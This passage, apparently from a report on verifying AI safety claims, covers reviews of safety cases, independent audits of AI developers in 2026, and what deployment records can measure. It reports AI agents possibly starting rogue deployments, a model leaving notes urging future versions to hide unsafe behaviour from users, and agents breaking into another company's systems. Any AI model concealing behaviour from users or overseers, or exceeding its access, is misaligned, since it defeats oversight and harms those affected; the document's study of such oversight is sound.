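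The comparison can't show that distance caused this difference, because the two teams also used different methods on different arguments. Barrett and colleagues recommend that reviewers work out their own risk pathways and pick the weakest parts of the argument before seeing what the developer thinks. A team with full access could get both advantages by doing this in its first week and opening the internal documents afterwards.

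### How much a verdict should change a reader's mind

A determined reviewer can find something to doubt in any argument, so the existence of defeaters is weak evidence about whether a system is safe. Reviewers in 2026 would probably have found gaps like those in Google DeepMind's safety case whether the model was safe or dangerous, since no developer yet meets the standards of aviation. The overall verdict is therefore almost no evidence about whether Gemini 2.5 Pro is safe (its likelihood ratio is close to 1), although it is a good reason not to rely on the safety case. The specific defeaters are more informative, because a reader who learns, for example, that eleven tests amount to about three knows how much to discount them.

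Assurance 2.0 lets developers accept some defeaters as remaining risks instead of eliminating them. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) treats a case as incomplete until developers have eliminated or accepted every defeater, and proposes that they deal with the most significant first. METR's grades similarly separate objections that would overturn the conclusion from those that would not. Google DeepMind's case lists 20 defeaters without ranking them, so readers have to work out for themselves which matter most.

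Counting defeaters can also make a review look more thorough than it was, because a developer could list dozens of weak objections and refute them all. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns against these "confidence-inflating" defeaters.

An argument that survives review may still have a false conclusion. Assurance 2.0 aims for an argument so well supported that no new information would change the verdict. In *Indefeasible Assurance*, Rushby concedes that in practice this means nobody can imagine information that would change it, and that only an omniscient judge could guarantee the truth. Meeting the standard shows that a belief is well justified, but the standard is only as strong as the reviewers' ability to imagine what could go wrong.

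Like an automatic grader, a review team catches only some faults. A developer or regulator could estimate the share it catches by planting known flaws in a safety case and counting how many the team finds. Barrett and colleagues suggest a related training exercise, in which new reviewers practise on a small case and compare their results with those of a team that has already reviewed it. Neither review gives a detection rate, so a reader has to judge the reviewers by their experience and the quality of the objections they raised.

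Evidence from use can make up for some of this uncertainty. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's later report on Claude Opus 4.6, it again judged the risk very low but not negligible, though it found several supporting claims weak. It would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

A review also depends on what the developer discloses. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much computing power had gone into its models, and it checked the checklist answers with only one employee. Anthropic's response to the mistake about training pressure is encouraging, because it looked into the question and reported a result that weakened its own argument. But METR was relying on Anthropic's good faith, since a company that wanted to hide the problem could have repeated its first answer and METR would have had little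 chance of noticing. Reviewers who use only published documents avoid relying on private assurances, but they can't check the published figures either.

### What a review has to publish

A review has to identify the exact claim and system version and describe the evidence the reviewers saw if it is to be more useful than QinetiQ's sign-off on the Nimrod safety case. It should also list what the reviewers asked for and did not get, because a refusal may be more informative than the documents they received.

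For each important statement, readers need to know whether the reviewers checked it or took the developer's word for it. METR makes this fairly clear in its 2025 review. It says that it could not verify the computing estimates, and marks where it relied on non-public evidence. It prints the questions in the assurance checklist, but it could not publish Anthropic's answers or even reveal which assumptions Anthropic had confirmed. The checklist may have given METR good reason for confidence, but readers have to take most of that on trust.

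The published review should also include the serious defeaters, even those the developer resolved. *Defeater Cards* recommends recording how severe each one is and any reason for dismissing it, so that others can check the reasoning. METR's count of significant issues fell from six to three. If readers could see the original six, they could judge whether Anthropic had found new evidence, narrowed a claim or only reworded a sentence. METR (2026) did better with the report on Claude Opus 4.6, publishing separate reviews of the February and March versions, with an appendix on the differences. It did the same in May for Anthropic's argument about the risks of automated AI research (METR, 2026).

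Finally, reviewers should state what would change their minds, preferably before they see the evidence. METR asked the same of Anthropic, recommending that its report make clear which evidence would alter the conclusion if it proved wrong. If reviewers of the imaginary assistant announce beforehand that they will reject the claim unless the checker catches 75% of planted false reports, readers can see that their approval was not guaranteed.

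## Independent audits: access, independence and the right to publish

In its 2025 review of Anthropic's risk report, METR depended on Anthropic's candour for much of its evidence. An audit should depend less on candour, because the auditor checks the developer's claims against the underlying records.

In the trial of the imaginary assistant, the developer's checker compared 40,000 replies with the log of tool calls and found no false reports. An auditor has to verify that result, which an adversarial reviewer can take as given. The auditor might draw a fresh random sample, confirm that the log records every tool call, plant some false reports to see how many the checker catches, and ask whether the developer had run the same comparison before and dropped the result.

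### What an auditor needs

Auditors need access to do this work. If the developer picks the replies that the auditor reads, a clean result is weak evidence about the other replies. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to interview staff and to see the model's internals, the training process, records of company decisions and how the company divides its computing power. The amount of access would depend on the audit's scope and how much confidence readers want from it.

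Auditors also need the expertise to notice when a test has failed, for example because a model only pretends to share its developer's aims. In October 2026 Anthropic made this expertise one of four conditions for outside evaluators. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) summarises the other three as independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish.

An auditor who takes no money from a developer may still depend on it operationally, because the auditor may need its cooperation for the next assessment. The auditor may soften a finding to keep that cooperation.

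None of Anthropic's four conditions covers who sets the scope of the audit. An honest and capable auditor can still mislead readers if the developer chose the scope. If the developer asks for an audit of web searches only, the auditor will miss cases where the assistant falsely claims to have edited a file. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own measures and to adjust the scope when they find something unexpected.

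Finally, the auditor must be free to report a bad result. Suppose an audit is favourable 95% of the time if a safety claim is true and 30% of the time if it is false. A favourable report then has a likelihood ratio of about 3.2. If the developer can hire up to three auditors in turn, suppress any unfavourable report and publish the first favourable one, and the auditors' errors are independent, it is almost certain to get a favourable report when the claim is true and has a 66% chance of getting one when it is false. Suppressing the unfavourable reports therefore lowers the ratio to about 1.5, even if every auditor does their job properly.

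Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for auditors in this way. Announcing each audit before it starts would also help, because readers would notice if the report never appeared.

### How much an audit takes on trust

Auditors always take something on trust. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much an audit depends on that trust. At AAL-1, which they regard as the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them and mainly reach conclusions about one system. At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look at risks across the whole company. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for all frontier AI, meaning systems no more than about a year behind the most advanced, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal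 for the leading developers.

They do not think AAL-3 and AAL-4 are feasible yet. At AAL-4, the top level, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important. For the imaginary assistant, auditors would have to establish that nobody had edited the log and that the model they tested was the one customers were using. An auditor at AAL-1 would probably accept the company's word on both.

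The levels also reflect how much of the company the auditors examine. Brundage and colleagues warn against "abstraction errors", in which someone judges the whole after checking only one component. For example, a thoroughly tested model can still do damage if nobody at the company reads the alerts from its monitors.

Some of the paper's many contributors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which do outside assessments and would gain from a larger market for them. But the paper also recommends measures that would constrain these organisations, including accreditation, compulsory disclosure of financial relationships, waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry, and an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation.

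The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, classifies outside assessments by purpose. In a confirmatory assessment, outsiders examine the developer's own work. They might rerun a test, ask whether it measures the right thing, or check whether the results support the conclusion. In a robustness assessment, they use their own methods, including attacks on the safeguards. The third category, supplementation, covers outsiders who provide skills or staff that the developer lacks, and is less about evaluating a safety claim.

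A confirmatory assessor of the imaginary assistant might repeat the comparison of 40,000 replies to check whether the developer's published figure is right. A robustness assessor might disconnect the search tool and see how the assistant replies to its users. This test can't verify the published figure, but it is more likely to find a problem that the developer never considered.

The Forum acknowledges that confirmation has limits. Rerunning tests takes time and computing power, and results vary because the models do not always give the same answer. A review of a test's design will not catch mistakes in how someone ran it. A review of the written argument covers the safeguards as the company designed them, but they may work differently under stress.

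The Forum's report describes what its members do or have considered, and it leaves developers to decide when to bring in assessors and how deeply to involve them. Even a well-run robustness assessment may therefore cover only the questions that a company was willing to ask.

### The arrangements of 2026

OpenAI has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, it arranged outside tests of capabilities including autonomy, deception and cyberattack skills. OpenAI described this as open-ended work in which outside teams apply their own methods. In 2026, several developers went further and gave outsiders non-public information about how they train, monitor and use their models.

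METR's Frontier Risk Report covers 16 February to 16 March 2026. It examines the risk that AI agents used internally by Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Each company let METR test its most capable internal models and read their raw chains of thought. The companies also gave METR information about their monitoring and internal use of AI. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one.

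METR organised the evidence by means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust against the companies' countermeasures. It expected this to change substantially within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

That summer, METR and another safety nonprofit, Redwood Research, each sent a researcher to OpenAI to test how it monitors its own agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they found several flaws, and OpenAI later told them it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

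In this pilot assessment, two people found several flaws in three weeks, which is good evidence that the system needed work. It is much weaker evidence about the system OpenAI uses now, because the evaluators assessed the system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was expanding it while they worked. Someone would have to test the system again to learn whether the fixes work.

In October, Anthropic announced three tiers of outside evaluators. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the first tier as narrow investigations that need Anthropic's approval before publication. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in this tier, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and has already published a pilot review of the previous one. Evaluators in the second tier get more information and can publish without approval. The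 third tier adds access similar to an employee's, and only METR is in it.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) set out the two organisations' terms in some detail. Both agreements are for embedded assessments, in which outsiders work on the developer's premises and in its systems for weeks or months.

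| Arrangement | Time and staff | Access | Redaction | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, four companies | One-month assessment window | Most capable internal models, raw chains of thought, information on monitoring and internal use | Companies could remove or anonymise their non-public information; METR noted only removals it thought highly relevant | No company veto over the public report, but a company could leave silently before approving use of its information |
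| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | 21 July to 11 August; one researcher each | Internal code, documents and some technical staff; escorted on site, with OpenAI's devices | OpenAI could redact, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had | A broad public summary; the full 61-page report went to OpenAI |
| METR at Anthropic (third tier) | Six staff | Similar to Anthropic's risk assessment teams, without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Narrow categories fixed in advance; METR may publicly dispute a redaction | No veto |
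| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four months; six staff | Agreed models and periods, training records, monitoring systems, approved employees | Confidential information, but not simply because it is unfavourable | Two public reports, which can explain the effect of redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December; OpenAI approves the staff | A handful of models, selected internal tests, transcripts, safety case documents | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Transluce controls the text but cannot publish results on internal-only models |

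OpenAI's other two agreements are less specific. OpenAI intends METR to examine its largest run of reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for misaligned behaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR would set its own priorities within that run. Under a preliminary agreement, METR would also test OpenAI's monitoring again. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs.

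In the Forum's terms, METR's work on the training run is a robustness assessment. Transluce's pilot is mainly confirmatory, because it reviews OpenAI's own alignment tests, though Transluce can also use some of its own. Goodfire's work looks more like supplementation. Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks it resembles contract work. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it gives outsiders less reason to believe claims about them.

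Neither Transluce nor Apollo can finish before 2027. Until they publish, the November agreements show that OpenAI is willing to give outsiders access but provide no evidence about its models.

### Access to people and records

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". Transluce says its own access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors had very narrow access and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

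Some audits need access to staff communications more than others. Transluce can review a set of alignment tests without reading the staff's messages, but an outsider learns what to ask for by reading messages and talking casually with staff. If a team abandoned a test because the results were hard to explain, the tests selected for review may contain no trace of it. Von Arx similarly said that interviews help assessors find their blind spots.

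OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no standards yet and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's assurance work, said the assessors had deep access to the tools and models that matter most for the claims under review. Transluce can ask for more access during the assessment and will publish its requests and whether OpenAI agreed to them, so readers should be able to judge whether OpenAI was generous with access.

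Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises the agreements more harshly. It notes that METR's assessment will be narrower than METR had proposed. METR had asked for nearly the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying the same questions would have. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but OpenAI acknowledged the narrower scope in a footnote.

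Anthropic's staff can share information with METR's team much as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. The main exceptions are customer data, legally privileged material and the model's architecture. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic fears leaks about architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic generally tries to share architectural details when the stakes justify it, after internal approval. An information barrier prevents even METR researchers on other projects with Anthropic from seeing the team's work.

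Excluding customer data greatly limited what METR could check. The claim about the imaginary assistant concerns the rate of false reports in ordinary conversations, which an auditor cannot measure without using those conversations in some way. Customers have good reason to want them kept private, but an auditor could write the instructions for a grader, have the company run it on the conversations and receive only the counts. Brundage and colleagues suggest something similar, with AI systems summarising material too sensitive to share. The auditor would still need to confirm that the company ran the grader unchanged on a fair sample.

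The embedded assessments of 2026 mostly examine whether models inside AI companies work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice if they did. A hospital will learn little from them about how often an assistant will mislead its nurses, however much access the assessors have.

### Apollo's four claims

Apollo Research will look for attempts by models to subvert their own or their successors' alignment or controls. OpenAI has reported that during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions advising its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

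Apollo has built its assessment around claims that could turn out to be false. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's version of them:

1. Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
2. Strong tests and red teaming do not bring out subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. Monitors or people could detect the reasoning behind subversion.

Apollo needs different evidence for each claim. For the first, it can search the training data and rewards for cases where a model scored well by getting around a check. For the second, it needs test results, but a model may recognise that it is being tested. The third concerns real work inside OpenAI, where a model has less reason to suspect a test.

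Apollo has good reason to treat detectability as a separate, fourth claim, because it supports the second and third. If Apollo finds no attempt at subversion in 30,000 independent tasks from internal use, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 10 attempts per 100,000 tasks. The bound rises to 20 if Apollo would have recognised only half of the attempts. Even that correction could be too small, because attempts that a model deliberately conceals may be the hardest to recognise and the most dangerous.

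This design makes it harder for Apollo to conclude vaguely that OpenAI's safety work is good. If Apollo finds strong evidence for three claims and none for the fourth, it can say so. Apollo also plans to list the questions it could not assess. The first of its two reports will cover training incentives, and the second tests, internal use and detectability.

The same precision limits what Apollo can see, because OpenAI gives it access only for the agreed claims, models and periods. If a different model did something alarming a month before the agreed period, Apollo might never see the record. OpenAI may also withhold information because sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable.

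### What employees can tell the assessors

Apollo may speak only to employees whom OpenAI has approved, although it can suggest names. The assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with staff only if it can establish the facts independently or OpenAI formally confirms ("attests to") them. If OpenAI refuses to attest to something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how this limits its conclusions.

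The attestation rule is easier to defend than the restriction on whom Apollo may talk to. An engineer may misremember a test, or an outsider may misunderstand a casual remark, and a formal answer lets the company correct the mistake. It also commits the company to a statement that others may later show to be false. If the company refuses to answer, the refusal is also useful evidence, provided Apollo can publish it.

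OpenAI told NPR, in a story carried by Boise State Public Radio, that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list. This helps when assessors already know whom to ask for, but does little for an employee who wants to report something without the company knowing. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) argues that OpenAI's recent firings show the danger of self-policing. Koch's organisation helps AI whistleblowers, so he can be expected to take their side, but fear of dismissal would deter people from speaking to assessors whether or not those firings were fair.

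METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff. The ordinary protection for trade secrets could still apply, because assessors can use a confidential interview to learn where to look without including it in their report.

### Money, goodwill and six people

METR takes no funding from AI companies and relies on donations from individuals, philanthropies and public bodies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and workspace. Goodfire's position is more complicated because, according to a report relayed by Mowshowitz, OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and Goodfire declined.

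An auditor that refuses payment from AI companies can still depend on them in other ways. METR acknowledges that its work relies on good relationships with the companies, and that this affected the Frontier Risk Report. It objected to redactions only when it had a relatively strong reason, and tried not to invite striking comparisons between companies. It also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main conclusion.

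METR stands by its conclusions, and most careful authors would leave out a claim they could not defend. But outsiders cannot tell how METR would have handled the same claim if it had not needed the company's cooperation again. One reader commented under METR's post that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

The companies also choose their assessors. OpenAI can reject individual members of Transluce's team on grounds of security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. It has reason to be careful, because evaluators could take secrets to a rival. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts and cooling-off periods, which could protect both OpenAI's secrets and the assessors' independence. Publishing the reason for each rejection would make it harder to use security as an excuse to exclude a critic.

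Another objection is that these teams are too small. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argued in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier developer. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, though it accepts that the comparison is imperfect. Krell pointed out that banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure.

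Recent experience supports Krell's concern. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two researchers from METR and one from another nonprofit investigated. They had two days at OpenAI at first and six in total. They had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. According to Mother Jones, Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, said these agents' output often lacked key details or was wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

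Six people may still be enough for a narrow question. If they check 300 randomly chosen incident records and find that the company handled every one properly, then by the rule of three it probably mishandled at most about 1% of all its recorded incidents. If they spend the same time on the most suspicious records, they will probably find more problems but cannot estimate how common those problems are. A small team should say which method it used for each conclusion. It should also name the areas it did not examine, since readers may otherwise assume it examined everything.

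### What the assessors can publish

Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they worried about trade secrets, according to Reuters reporting carried by CNA. Anthropic became more open as its talks went on. Both companies have a fair point about some details, since information about a weak safeguard can help an attacker and information about training can help a competitor. But the same information may be the evidence for a safety finding.

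Anthropic's agreement with METR deals with this by fixing the categories for redaction in advance and letting METR say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, so readers know that something is missing. In the summer pilot at OpenAI, METR and Redwood could not reveal redactions independently, so readers of their summary could not tell whether it was complete or heavily redacted. METR and Redwood expected more transparency in future, and OpenAI's terms with Apollo and Transluce provide it.

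The companies had no right to approve the Frontier Risk Report as a whole, which METR considers a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements. But METR flagged a redaction only when it thought the missing information was highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgment it describes as subjective.

All four named companies stayed to the end, but because participants could leave silently, readers cannot know whether a fifth withdrew after seeing its private report. If companies with worse results are more likely to leave, a report on those that remain makes the industry look safer than it is. METR offered the option to leave silently to get companies to take part at all, which is understandable for a first attempt. Now that four have taken part, it would be reasonable to publish the list of participants at the start of the next round.

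Transluce faces the most awkward restriction. It will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but cannot publish the results for such models. OpenAI says that its initial assessments focus on models during training and internal use, so the public may learn least about the models that the assessments are mainly meant to cover. The full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, to which Transluce can also take disputes directly. The committee can press OpenAI to act on a bad result, but the public will have no direct way of learning about that result.

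### Audits and the law

These arrangements are voluntary, and a developer that dislikes the questions can decline to renew the arrangement. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI links its November agreements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. Anthropic has signed the accord too. The accord is also voluntary, so it adds public pressure but creates no legal duty.

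The European Union gives outside evaluation more legal weight. Companies that sign its 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to having qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risks, meaning serious risks on a very large scale. The main exceptions are for models about as safe as one that has already passed a full assessment, and for companies that looked for qualified evaluators early enough but could not find any. Signing is voluntary, but developers that refuse must show in some other way that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's commitment also covers only tests of models, which are much more limited than an audit of the company.

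US state bills on AI audits include Illinois's SB 315 and California's SB 813 and AB 1405. In its 2025 form, SB 813 would let state-approved private bodies certify AI systems, and would give certified developers some protection in lawsuits over injuries. That protection would reward developers for seeking an outside check, but it would also give them a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. AB 1405 would require auditors to enrol with a state agency. This could expose incompetent or dishonest auditors, but would not by itself give auditors access to developers.

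A legal duty could stop companies from refusing an audit or quietly withdrawing from one, but it would not guarantee good audits. If the law requires only a signed report, companies can satisfy it with the kind of paperwork that failed on the Nimrod, and few organisations can yet do the work well. Brundage and colleagues therefore want to expand the supply of auditors and check their quality while increasing demand.

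They also recommend that governments require audits when they buy AI for fields such as health and defence. Private customers could do the same without waiting for a law. A hospital group buying the imaginary assistant could name the claim and the auditor in its contract, give the auditor access to its own logs, and require the full report whatever the result.

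## What records from deployed systems can and cannot measure

A hospital that shares its logs with an auditor provides a small amount of deployment telemetry. The developer of a popular assistant has far more, because its servers handle every conversation in its own products. But turning records into a published failure rate takes several steps, and each one can miss real failures or add false ones.

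### From an event to a statistic

Suppose the imaginary assistant gives 100 million replies in its first three months, and 10,000 of them falsely report a search or other tool use. That is exactly the claimed limit of 10 per 100,000. A false report counts towards the published rate only if all of this happens:

1. The developer keeps a record of the conversation and the tool calls.
2. A grader or a user flags the reply.
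3. A person confirms that the flag is right.
4. An analyst divides the confirmed failures by the right measure of exposure.

Suppose the developer does not keep 30 million of the replies, perhaps because users chose a setting that deletes their conversations. If those replies fail as often as the others, 7,000 false reports remain in the log. A grader that catches 60% of them flags 4,200, and reviewers confirm them all. An analyst who divides 4,200 by all 100 million replies reports a rate of 4.2 per 100,000, less than half the true rate. Dividing by the 70 million retained replies gives 6 per 100,000, and correcting for the 40% that the grader misses gives the true rate of 10.

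Even the corrected figure depends on the assumption that the missing replies resemble the retained ones. If users who delete their conversations get false reports twice as often as other users, the true rate is 13 per 100,000 and the claim is false, but nobody could discover this from the log.

The gap is larger for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computer. The developer receives no record of what those copies do. Someone who wants to remove the safeguards will probably use a downloaded copy, so a rate from the developer's own website may leave out the riskiest use.

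### Finding patterns without reading the conversations

Privacy is a common reason for these gaps. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes how Anthropic studies the use of its assistant, Claude, without staff reading ordinary conversations. A language model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details. Software groups similar summaries into clusters, and a model writes a title and description for each one. Before analysts see the results, the system discards clusters that come from too few accounts or conversations, and a final check removes descriptions that still contain private information.

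In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio recovered the known mix of topics with 94% accuracy. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. Anthropic's audit of 5,000 real conversations found no private information in the final clusters, but *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a later outside study, examines how to extract such information from Clio's output.

Clio can reveal problems that nobody had thought to measure. In one large cluster of conversations, many accounts were asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators found that the accounts were working together and removed them.

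Clio also showed where Anthropic's safety classifiers, which automatically detect harmful use, made errors. They flagged only 31% of the conversations in a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text, but flagged job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. A published rate of harmful use based on these flags would have undercounted some harms and included harmless requests. These findings suggest where the classifiers make errors but do not measure their error rates, because Tamkin and colleagues treated another model's ratings as correct.

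Clio's main weakness as evidence for a safety claim is that it discards small clusters to protect privacy, which also discards rare events. Tamkin and colleagues accept that Clio cannot prove that a behaviour is absent and is of little use for finding a single case of extreme misuse. For safety investigations, Anthropic drops the minimum cluster size and lets a few authorised staff trace results to individual accounts. These investigations still exclude customers whose contracts forbid Anthropic to retain their data, and the published results exclude all business customers.

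To measure a rate, a developer has to give a grader a fixed definition and run the grader on a random sample, as Williams and colleagues did with ChatGPT traffic. Clio is more useful for deciding what to define.

### OpenAI's estimates of users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress:

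| Sign in the conversation | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thoughts or plans | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The choice of denominator changes how large the problem looks. Psychosis and mania seem seven times rarer when OpenAI counts messages instead of users, because even a person in crisis sends many ordinary messages. The user rate of 0.07% would be 350,000 people a week, based on the 500 million weekly users OpenAI had reported that spring. The two figures for suicide also use different definitions. The share of users covers explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts.

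These figures measure exposure, the number of people to whom a bad reply from ChatGPT might do serious harm. They do not give a failure rate, which would be the share of those conversations in which ChatGPT replied badly. OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 had cut unsatisfactory replies in difficult mental health conversations by 65% in live traffic, but did not give the starting rate. A 65% cut would leave 10.5% of replies unsatisfactory if the starting rate was 30%, or about 1% if it was 3%.

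OpenAI did publish absolute scores from a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations, in which the share of satisfactory replies rose from 27% to 92%. It selected these conversations for their difficulty, as it did its harassment prompts, so the scores do not measure how often replies are satisfactory in ordinary use.

The grading is uncertain too. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 of ChatGPT's replies and agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was acceptable. Two clinicians who each approved 75% of replies at random would agree on 62.5% of them. A failure rate therefore depends a good deal on who does the grading. The agreement figures also do not measure whether clinicians would agree about which users had signs of psychosis, which the estimates in the table depend on.

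OpenAI explained that its detection system has to tolerate false alarms to find a useful share of cases. It did not publish the system's error rates or the size of the sample behind the estimates, and outsiders had no conversations to grade. The figures also don't show what happened to these people afterwards. OpenAI warned that its methods would change and that later figures might not be comparable. If it reported next year that 0.05% of users showed signs of psychosis or mania, readers could not tell whether users were doing better or the detector had changed.

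The estimates are still useful because they show that the situation is common enough to study, and OpenAI had little to gain from exaggerating it.

### Four mismatches, and the case of self-driving cars

Lin and colleagues describe four ways in which accurate records can fail to support a claim about a deployed system:

- Construct mismatch: the records count something other than what the claim is about.
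- Exposure mismatch: the count has no denominator, or the wrong one.
- Domain mismatch: the system was working under different conditions from those in the claim.
- Capture mismatch: what enters the records depends on who keeps them and how.

They illustrate these with self-driving cars, which have some of the best public records of any AI system.

California's disengagement reports are an example of construct mismatch. For years, companies testing self-driving cars in the state had to report each time a safety driver took over because of a technical failure or another concern. People used these numbers to compare companies, but the state's motor vehicle department explains in *Autonomous vehicle permit holders in California logged more than 9 million test miles* that it did not design the reports for that. A company that tells its drivers to take over at the first doubt may well test more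 safely than one whose drivers wait, but it will report more disengagements.

The department changed the rules in 2026, arguing in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that companies had been overreporting routine takeovers unrelated to safety. Test drivers' takeovers now count only if a fault stopped the system from driving reliably. Companies must also report immobilised vehicles and hard braking, according to CCJ's *California sets rules for driverless trucking*. These measures relate more directly to danger, but they cannot be compared with the earlier disengagement rates. Under the old rules, the department also stopped collecting data once a company moved from testing to full deployment, a gap that legislators complained about in a 2024 bill, *CA AB3061*.

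Federal crash reports come closer to measuring harm. Since 2021, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. Its order originally covered any physical contact, however slight, whereas human drivers often don't report even crashes that injure someone. Comparing raw counts would therefore make automated vehicles look worse relative to human drivers than they are.

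Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, worked through these reports for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers. They read the description of each incident and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They had to discard most of the records before they could compare Waymo's driverless taxis with human drivers:

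| What remained, July 2021 to December 2024 | Number |
|---|---|
| Reports in the federal files | 1,692 |
| Separate incidents, after removing duplicates | 977 |
| Crashes on public roads, with automation on and a usable description | 736 |
| Crashes that a reasonable person would or might have reported | 159 |
| Of these, crashes involving Waymo vehicles | 89 |
| Of these, crashes with no human driver | 64 |

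The descriptions are a weak basis for such judgments. The companies write them, nearly all contain redactions, and some are completely blacked out. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to read the descriptions and compared its answers with the coded fields of the same reports. The coded fields named a police agency in 512 crashes. In 237 of those, the description did not mention the police and the model judged the crash too minor to report.

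The model's answers also tended to reflect the company's point of view. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle had hit the other one, but the model's answers matched the records in only seven. An AI grader that reads an assistant's own account of a search but not the log could make the same kind of error.

Jang found that even the coded fields need interpretation. Waymo enters "None" as the operator of a driverless car, while Cruise entered a remote operator. A researcher who selects "None" for 2021 to 2024 therefore gets 455 Waymo incidents and one from another company. Tow records can also mislead about severity, because fleets tow any car that cannot resume driving itself, even after a light impact. About half of the driverless cars in crashes were empty, so they had no occupants to injure. Jang estimates that this accounts for about 42% of the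 apparent difference in severity between automated and human crashes.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Federal crash reports contain no mileage, so they cannot give a crash rate by themselves. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, but most of its competitors publish little or none, so Teoh and colleagues could calculate a rate only for Waymo. According to Smart Cities Dive, Waymo's cars had 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, a rate 68% lower.

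With only 64 crashes, allowing for chance alone puts Waymo's crash rate roughly 60% to 76% below the human rate. Judgments about which crashes to count add uncertainty, but probably not enough to change the conclusion. Waymo's rate over about 50 million miles would match the human one only if about 139 crashes had been wrongly excluded, more than twice as many as were counted. Waymo's cars were also rear-ended at a 40% lower rate, which weakens the suspicion that they avoid hitting others by braking so abruptly that others hit them.

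Waymo's own comparison covers far more driving, 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. It also reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, or about three where human drivers would have had 58.

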